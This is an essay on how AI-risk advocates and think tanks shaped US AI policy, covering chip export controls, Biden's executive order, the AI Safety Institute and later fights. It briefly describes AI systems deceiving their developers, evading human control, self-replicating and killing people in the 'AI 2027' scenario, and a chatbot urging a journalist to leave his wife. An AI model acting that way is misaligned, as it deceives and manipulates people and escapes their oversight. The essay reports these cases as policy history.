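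These are small sums by Washington's standards. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures. But Congress has very few people who understand AI. Irwin (2026), in the newsletter *Transformer*, reported in October that no member of the House appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. In an office without such a specialist, a fellow who understands the technology may draft the questions for a hearing or explain to the member what a bill would do. None of this proves that a fellow changed a decision, which would require examining a particular case.

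### What the October 2022 rule did

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the chip rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, for selling China any chip that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large AI models, performed 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, and had a transfer rate of exactly 600. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, nearly the same chip with the transfer rate cut to 400. A year later, the bureau dropped the transfer condition to close that loophole.

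The rule also restricted the machines and software needed to make advanced chips and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make them. China could therefore neither buy the best chips nor easily learn to produce its own.

### Who proposed it

Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology on the National Security Council, was among the officials most responsible for the export controls. He had been a senior fellow at CSET. Saif Khan, who had written much of CSET's research on chips, also joined the council's staff. Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 until he left for RAND. Horizon played a much smaller part, because its first fellows were only starting in 2022.

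These people had argued for something similar in print. In 2020 Khan and a colleague published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, which proposed tight controls on chipmaking equipment. A national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt and whose members included Matheny, recommended in March 2021 that the United States keep China at least two generations behind in chipmaking. In June 2022 CSET published *Silicon Twist*, a study of Chinese military purchase records that identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies.

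The claim that CSET influenced the rule easily passes its hoop test, since CSET's ideas and staff reached the White House before the decision. But the rule did not exactly match what CSET had asked for. Khan wanted China to keep depending on foreign chips, so that democracies could refuse to sell them for military uses and repression while still selling them for ordinary uses. The officials stopped most sales of the best chips, whoever the buyer was.

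### The reasons officials gave

In the rule, the bureau said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and improve autonomous weapons. It also cited human rights abuses, including surveillance, but did not mention extinction or loss of control. Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies.

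Military competition is enough to explain the decision, though an official who privately feared superintelligence might also have cited military reasons because they are easier to defend. The Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying chips to Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015, citing nuclear weapons research. The first Trump administration cut off Huawei, restricted China's biggest chipmaker and pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. These measures all came before anyone from CSET worked in Biden's White House. Chhabra had served in Obama's White House and written about competition with China at Brookings, another think tank, so he would probably have had a senior post in 2021 even without CSET.

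The technical details of the export controls fit CSET's influence better than the decision to impose them does. Simulating a nuclear explosion needs precise arithmetic on long numbers, and the rule dealt with supercomputers for that purpose separately. Its chip thresholds combined a high score on 8-bit operations with a fast link to other chips, which is what a company needs to train a large AI model. Somebody in the government understood this by 2022, before ChatGPT, and thought it important enough to write into law. CSET had spent three years producing people who understood it. But the officials who wrote the thresholds could have cared about large models only because armies might use them, so the thresholds are weak evidence of whether they feared AI itself.

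The United States would very probably have restricted chip exports to China within a few years even without the philanthropic money. The first controls might have come later and targeted AI less precisely.

People who fear AI disagree about whether this was a success. For those who believe any superintelligence would kill everyone, the rule was no help, because it left American companies free to train anything they liked. Others think an American lead could give the leading companies time to be careful, and Amodei has defended chip controls partly for that reason. So far the companies have mostly used the time to compete with each other. The controls may also have made it harder to persuade China to join an agreement.

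### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2026 defence bill

President Trump's second administration loosened the controls. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the A100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had tried to restrict exports further with the GAIN AI Act, introduced that August, which would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for top chips. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators took it out after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support.

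Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office, and when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, the office did not answer. The fellow's presence is weak evidence of influence, because Banks had served on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party before he moved to the Senate in January 2025 and needed no persuading about China. Senators with his views may be the ones who want a fellow who understands chips.

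Three new bills did better in 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describe what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks leads in the Senate, would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months.
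- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, to catch smugglers.
- The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict more chipmaking equipment.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three. By July, lawmakers were moving to put them into the defence bill, and Beijing had denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, argued that the measures could make the United States less competitive.

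In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed a past relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. She had been an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that prosecutors were investigating over chip smuggling. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Within days, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Jensen Huang testified in early December. By 9 December the House's final defence bill contained all three measures, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass them within days.

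Lawmakers had written the bills months before the scandal, so it explains only the timing. The bills' sponsors talked about national security throughout, as the Biden administration had. Banks and his Democratic ally Elizabeth Warren called in a joint statement on 9 November for cutting off "pathways through which China accesses advanced chips".

People who worry about AI catastrophe were involved in this fight. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that also wants safety rules for AI companies, campaigned for the measures. These groups had the most influence on the Chip Security Act. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that grew out of an effective altruist research group, published a study of how to check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. The bill appeared a year later. Locating chips would help to stop smuggling to China,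 and it would also help inspectors to verify a treaty limiting AI development if governments ever signed one. MIRI's proposed ban would need a tool of this kind. Bill Foster, the physicist and Illinois Democrat who introduced the House bill with a Republican colleague, speaks of keeping chips out of "the wrong hands". That argument was surely more persuasive than treaty verification to most of the committee, which passed the bill unanimously.

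### The Gladstone report

The chip controls gave officials a way to do something they already wanted to do. Advocates with access to officials achieved much less when they asked for something officials did not want, as a report for the State Department shows.

In November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, the department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gave officials technical briefings, to study the dangers of advanced AI under a $250,000 contract. Gladstone's staff interviewed more than 200 people, including employees of the leading AI companies. *Defense in Depth*, the report they published in March 2024, warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

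Their proposals were close to what doomers had been asking for. They said Congress should make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, and companies would still need the government's permission for their largest models below it. They also said the government should urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty.

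The department had paid for the report but did not endorse it, and the report carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views. Gregory Allen, an export control expert at another Washington think tank, told *Time* that the main proposal was "extremely unlikely" to become policy. He was right, as Congress set no limit on training and created no agency.

Gladstone rates very highly if influence is measured by meetings and contracts, since few advocates ever get the government to pay for their argument. But it got almost none of the policies it wanted. Its briefings may have made some officials more worried, though no public decision shows this.

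### The charge of distraction

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance or job losses think the money for AI safety has done harm by drawing attention to speculative disasters and away from people whom algorithms already treat unfairly. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that made this complaint and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

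Critics quoted by Politico feared that the funded fellows in Congress would steer lawmakers towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy, which funded the fellows, had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a licensing system that kept out small competitors might benefit people close to it. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

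Zwetsloot answered most of this in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He said that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular outcomes. Fellows and their hosts set the agenda, and some fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for fairness and on technology in Africa. He added that former employees of AI companies often criticise those companies. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows doubt the apocalyptic arguments and have published essays against them. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, defends Horizon more generally by arguing that officials who understand the technology are less likely to regulate it too much or too little.

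These replies are stronger against the charge that donors give fellows orders than against the charge that fellows are selected for their views. A donor does not need to instruct anyone if the fellowship mostly attracts people who already share the donor's concerns. Horizon says it does not screen for beliefs, but applicants hear about fellowships through friends and newsletters, and in 2022 many of those were part of the effective altruism movement. But a fellow who pushed a private agenda in a senator's office would have to get it past the senator and the permanent staff.

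Congress's later actions do not fit the charge very well. In May 2024 Schumer and the three senators with fellows published a plan for AI policy. It covered discrimination and jobs as well as long-term risks, and its most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. Civil rights groups found it weak on discrimination, with some reason, but it also contained no strict rules against catastrophe. The best-known AI law Congress has passed since then, the Take It Down Act of 2025, addresses a present harm by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Congress has passed no law requiring companies to keep control of their models.

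Congress passes few laws restricting any large industry, especially one that lobbies as heavily as the AI industry. This is a simpler explanation for the lack of other AI rules than the claim that talk of extinction crowded them out. If such talk had that much influence, it would probably have produced some rules of its own.

### Testing distraction by experiment

The charge also rests on the claim that people who hear about extinction will care less about everyday harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

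The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the items differed in content rather than tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

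Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment found a similar tendency on a ten-point scale, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers, who had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, corrected for testing so many.

The effects on immediate harms varied:

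| Rating of immediate harms after headlines about extinction | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, first experiment (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, third experiment (1 to 5) | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood, second experiment (1 to 10) | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, second experiment (1 to 10) | −0.42 | Narrowly missed (p = 0.051) |
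| Impact, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall in perceived impact looks like distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The headlines about AI catastrophe had not displaced worries about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simple version of the charge, at least for members of the public who read a few headlines. But the experiments did not test years of exposure, and the participants were not legislators. Concern is also the wrong thing to measure in Congress, because a senator can worry about both kinds of harm and still have only one hearing slot to fill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. A direct test would compare how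 bills and hearings changed in offices after a Horizon fellow arrived with how they changed over the same period in similar offices without one.

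## The 2023 open letters and President Biden's AI order

Think tanks and funded fellows work mostly out of public view, but in 2023 people who feared AI catastrophe also tried publicity. That October, President Biden signed a long executive order on AI that included several things they had asked for. Even without the letters, though, the White House would have had to respond to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022.

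### Letters, hearings and promises

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. It also wanted a new regulator, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter a week later, among them Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The number of signatories later passed 31,000.

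No laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not attribute this to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. Musk signed the letter, which was dated about two weeks after he incorporated xAI.

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a *Time* article on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. At a White House press briefing the next day, a Fox News reporter quoted his prediction that everyone on Earth would die. There was laughter, and the press secretary replied that the government was already working on AI risks. Few writers prompt a question at a White House briefing within a day of publication, but nothing suggests that the article changed policy.

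On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of the White House deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, recounts that officials told the four to come back in a month with ideas for rules.

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Senator Blumenthal opened with the harms of earlier technology, such as the exploitation of personal data and the spread of disinformation. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, and CNAS (2023), a national security think tank, highlighted his support for licensing in its comments the next day. Blumenthal also quoted Altman's 2015 warning about the threat to humanity's existence, which echoed the doomers, but suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs.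 Altman answered the question about jobs, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what he feared most.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* quotes in full. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it. The statement asked for no policy, which made it easy to sign. It probably did more than the pause letter to make extinction a respectable subject, because people building the technology were now among those warning about it.

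On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September. The companies promised to let outside experts test their models before release and to publish the results, but they faced no penalty for breaking these commitments. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, says in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024) that the idea of publishing such reports came from civil society. AI ethics researchers had proposed them in 2018 as "model cards", for reasons unrelated to extinction. The dangers to test for included bias, biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Christiano's group had tested GPT-4 for that last ability before its release, so this item almost certainly came from people worried about loss of control.

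The Senate moved more slowly. Four days after the announcement, Amodei told Blumenthal's subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether the Senate would "actually act," according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*.

Senator Schumer responded with nine closed forums. At the first, on 13 September, he asked Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman, Bill Gates and the other guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. This did not commit them to any particular rules, since he had not asked what the rules should be. The forum on doomsday scenarios took place on 6 December, five weeks after Biden signed his order, so it cannot have influenced the order.

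### What Biden ordered

Biden signed the order on 30 October. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists eight principles, and only the first is mainly about safety. The others concern innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.

The doomers' concerns appear in section 4. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly capable model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of how:

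- The model could make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.
- It could find and exploit software flaws automatically.
- It could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

Companies that were building such models, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the models' weights from theft, and how the models performed in red-team tests, which are attempts to make a system misbehave. Until the government wrote its own guidance on testing, companies had to report any results on biological weapons, software attacks and self-replication, among other things. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

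The order also set provisional thresholds. Reporting applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also applied to any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, the smallest such cluster would reach the general limit for a model in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

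or about 12 days. Real training runs are much less efficient, so it would take longer.

No known model had exceeded the order's reporting threshold when Biden signed it, and none released while the order was in force is publicly known to have done so. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about a fifth of the threshold. Companies still had to report plans to train models above it. In *On the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, called the reporting requirements the biggest thing in the document and summed up the rule for companies as "do whatever you want as long as you tell us".

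### RAND's requests and RAND's drafts

Matheny, by then head of RAND, had made a similar request two weeks before the date of the pause letter. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) suggested that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, presented to a House committee in June, Matheny (2023) proposed that companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips and training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Biden used the 10^26 figure four months later.

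Alstott (2023), a RAND colleague who had also worked in Biden's White House, went further in September. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott asked for six measures, including independent safety assessments, with power to hold back a model that failed them. The table compares the main requests with the order.

| Request | Who made it | What the order did |
|---|---|---|
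| A six-month pause | Future of Life Institute | Nothing |
| Licences for the most capable models | Altman, and the institute in a second letter on 25 October | Nothing |
| A new regulator | The institute and Altman | Gave the work to existing agencies |
| Reports on training runs above 10^26 operations | Matheny | Adopted, with the same number |
| Reports on large clusters | Matheny (1,000 chips), Alstott (10,000) | Adopted, with a much higher threshold |
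| Independent assessment, and power to hold back unsafe models | Alstott | Companies reported their own test results |
| Security against theft of models | Alstott | Companies reported what security they had |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences | Alstott | Made a condition of federal research funding |
| Watermarks on AI output | The institute and Matheny | Told the Commerce Department to write guidance |

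Advocates got most of the measures that would give the government information, but none that would let it stop a company. This was partly because a president can't create a licensing system for an industry without Congress. But Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that he did not want the government to limit AI's potential unduly, so the White House might not have used such a power anyway.

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped to write the order. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, summarised the report in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that RAND's senior information scientist (the title Alstott used in his testimony) and other staff had reportedly given the White House "substantial" written drafts and been particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson said only that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.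 Cruz was hostile to the order and to RAND, but Matheny himself had told staff about RAND's involvement before Biden signed the order.

If Politico was right, the drafts are close to conclusive evidence that RAND influenced the wording of section 4. The shared figure of 10^26 is much weaker evidence, because anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the existing ones might have picked the next power of ten. Researchers from several universities, think tanks and AI companies had suggested the same number in a paper that July.

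Cruz also claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. This is an exaggeration, as the rows on assessment and security show. Officials didn't copy RAND's figure for clusters either. A cluster would need about 160,000 of the A100 chips covered by the 2022 export controls, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer H100s, to reach Biden's threshold. Someone in the government evidently decided to exempt all but the largest data centres.

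RAND had easy access to the people in charge. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while in the White House, brought in Buchanan from CSET under a 1970 law that Horizon also uses for its fellows. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The order's critics had a stronger case about Matheny, who was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust while RAND worked on rules for Anthropic and its competitors. He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest.

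### What officials say moved them

In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan says he became convinced of AI's importance between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out how reliably AI improves with more computing power. He names a 2020 paper on these "scaling laws", by Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic, as probably the strongest technical signal. He then cites GPT-3, ChatGPT and a February 2023 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose, whom Microsoft's chatbot had urged to leave his wife. He credits the article with bringing AI to the attention of non-technical people. He does not describe himself as a convert to the doomers' argument or mention the pause letter in this account.

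This is a recollection, and he was doing some advisory work for Anthropic by the time he gave it. But his earlier writing supports it, since he wrote in 2020 that the United States should focus on computing power in its competition with China. People who feared AI had helped persuade him that it would be powerful, but he did not come to share their main fear. According to the summary of his interview for Geopolitics Decanted's *All Things AI*, "Terminator AIs" are not coming to kill us, but evil people using AI might.

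In the spring of 2023 Reed met Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who runs the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit Reed had helped set up. Harris and two colleagues told him that AI would soon be able to find holes in computer code instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. They also said society had already lost its first battle with AI, over social media. Reed says the meeting strengthened his belief that AI would shake the foundations of American life. Personal contact with an advocate therefore had some effect, although Reed was already hostile to the big technology companies and had put AI on a list of policy problems in 2021. He came away from the meeting mainly afraid that people would no longer be able to tell what was real. He told his interviewer that the White House worried about home-made bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

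*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Reed as saying that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog and hearing about voice cloning. Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media. He met technology executives, scientists and civil rights groups, and a meeting to review the final order lasted 70 minutes instead of 30. Good Morning America reported that former President Obama also advised the White House and discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June.

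In the best-known story about the order, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David with Reed. Reed said that if the president had not already been worried, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The film, which contains the doomers' idea of an AI beyond human control, may have added to Biden's concern, but it can't have started the White House's work on AI. It opened in July, months after Biden had seen ChatGPT demonstrated and his staff had summoned the companies.

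### What would have been in the order anyway

Biden's order would very probably have included its sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy even without the doomers. His staff had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and Boak and O'Brien describe strong pressure from labour and civil rights groups in 2023. Biden himself also championed watermarking because he wanted to protect older people from fraudulent calls, though the Future of Life Institute had asked for it too.

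It is harder to tell whether warnings of AI catastrophe led to the order's rules on synthetic DNA. The government had published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and after Covid-19 any administration had reason to strengthen it. But warnings from RAND and Amodei that AI could help people make biological weapons gave officials a reason to include DNA screening in an order about AI.

Without the advocates, the order would probably not have included the threshold based on training compute or the references to self-replication and evading human control. Nobody would write those provisions out of fear of scammers, job losses or biased algorithms. A national security official might have wanted reports on large training runs to know who was building what, and Buchanan might have asked for them without RAND's help. Even so, his old employer and RAND both received money from Open Philanthropy,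 and most of the researchers who had developed the idea of regulating AI by computing power belonged to the same circle.

RAND also benefited from the administration's haste. Biden had told his staff that "we can't move at a normal government pace", so officials needed technical text within months, and few people outside the companies could write it. The public campaign may also have made RAND's proposals look moderate, since reporting a training run is a small thing to ask of a company that others want to shut down. None of the officials quoted here said that it did.

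### The US AI Safety Institute

On 1 November, Vice President Harris announced in London that the United States would create an AI Safety Institute. She was in Britain for the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Buchanan says the institute came out of Biden's order, which had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing AI. But the order had not called for a new institute by that name. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a British one six days earlier, and the summit gave the Americans a good reason to do the same.

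Advocates who warn of AI catastrophe may therefore have influenced US policy partly through the British government. Sunak had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in May 2023, and the statement issued afterwards mentioned existential threats. Without these advocates, NIST would probably still have written testing guidelines, since it had published a general framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. It seems less likely that the US would have set up a separate body concerned mainly with the most capable models.

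Elizabeth Kelly, a White House aide who had worked on the order, became the institute's director, and Christiano became its head of AI safety. Its staff wrote guidance on topics such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The institute could not demand access to models or block a release, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before release, and it tested models from both companies that autumn.

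Members of Congress had doubts about the arrangement almost immediately. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) describes a letter in which the House Science Committee questioned how NIST was carrying out its new duties and how research from groups like RAND might affect them. Members wanted to know how good that research was, a fair question in a field with few established methods.

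### Congress and the limits of an order

Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system in September 2023, after both had heard company heads warn of grave danger. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of another hearing a year later shows that their framework still included licensing and that they were still urging colleagues to act. The Senate never voted on the framework, and Congress passed no law making Biden's reporting rules permanent.

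Biden's officials carried out much of the order. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) describes the work agencies reported after three months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the largest developers report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back, 20 January 2025.

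## The Trump administration, from rejecting AI safety to testing models

In their platform of July 2024, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. They did not mention extinction. Three days after repealing the order, Trump signed another that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. The duty to report very large training runs, the part of Biden's order that most clearly came from the advocates, had lasted less than 15 months. Yet by the summer of 2026 Trump's officials were deciding when AI companies could release their best models, a power Biden had never claimed.

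### The reversal of 2025

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). He also told governments to ask whether the safety rules a big company wanted would help the public or the company. He had raised a similar suspicion at a Senate hearing in July 2024, when he worried that executives who described terrible dangers wanted regulation that would protect their own lead. So the warnings of 2023 had reached Vance through people he distrusted, and they seem to have made him warier of regulation.

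David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, wrote on X in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals behind, but several companies' models had stayed close in performance. But nobody had yet built a system that could improve itself without human help, so that forecast was still untested. In October, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI, Sacks accused the company of using fear to win rules that would hold back its competitors.

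Trump's officials kept more of Biden's AI safety work than their speeches suggested. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it kept testing models. That July, Trump promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, and the White House published a plan with more than 90 federal actions, according to CIO Dive. In the plan, officials told CAISI to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks and asked for research on how to understand and control AI systems. Axios overlooks CAISI's survival when it writes that the administration spent its first year dismantling every meaningful Biden safety effort.

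### The fight over state laws

With no federal rules expected, the advocates' best remaining chance was state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state laws with a federal measure is called preemption. Senator Cruz's version tied the ban to federal broadband funding.

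Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year compromise with Cruz but then abandoned it because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because the clause was going to fail once Blackburn had withdrawn, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

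Forty state attorneys general had opposed the ban, as had 17 Republican governors, who did not want Washington to take away their powers. Child safety groups, unions, civil rights groups and the music industry also opposed it, and so did people who feared an AI catastrophe. Amodei argued in *The New York Times* that a ten-year ban was too blunt when AI was changing so fast, and the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against it. The concerns of some right-wing populists fell between those of people who feared catastrophe and those of the other opponents. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, has called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in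 the history of mankind".

Preemption would almost certainly have failed in 2025 even if no one who feared extinction had opposed it. Blackburn's change of mind mattered most, and she cited present harms as her reason. Most of the state laws at risk dealt with deepfakes, discrimination, children and similar matters, since neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act had yet become law. But those who feared extinction gained a great deal from a victory that others had mostly won, because both acts became law within six months.

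Republican leaders tried to revive preemption in that year's defence bill and failed again. Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state laws that conflicted with federal policy, so that a task force could challenge them in court, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Trump singled out a Colorado law. By June 2026, according to another firm, Pillsbury, the Justice Department had joined a suit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's rules on discrimination by algorithms, and lawmakers had circulated a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so California's and New York's safety acts survived.

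### Vance and "AI 2027"

In the same month that the House voted for preemption, Vance gave the advocates some hope. In April 2025 a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published "AI 2027", a detailed story about the next few years in which an American company automates its own AI research, China steals one of its models, and the company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it. "AI 2027" has two endings. In one, the company slows down and regains control. In the other, it keeps racing China, and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

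That May, Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on". Douthat had just interviewed Kokotajlo, so Vance almost certainly meant "AI 2027". Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance answered that he did not know, because if China did not pause too, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

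Very few advocates have seen their work reach a vice president within weeks. Vance's remark is good evidence that the paper reached him, because he volunteered it and had little partisan reason to invent it. It is much weaker evidence that the paper persuaded him, since he might have mentioned it out of politeness to a columnist who had featured its author. He also drew on the half of the story that fitted his existing views, the race with China, and treated it as a reason not to stop, much as Altman had in 2015. The administration's policy did not visibly change in the following months.

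Vance's concern became visible in April 2026. He and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent company and Microsoft about security a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* attributes his growing worry to a White House briefing on the model. "AI 2027" had described AI systems that were expert hackers, so reading it may have prepared him to take the briefing seriously, though nothing he has said in public confirms this. Semafor reported that a month later, opponents of a testing order found allies among his staff.

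### The testing order of June 2026

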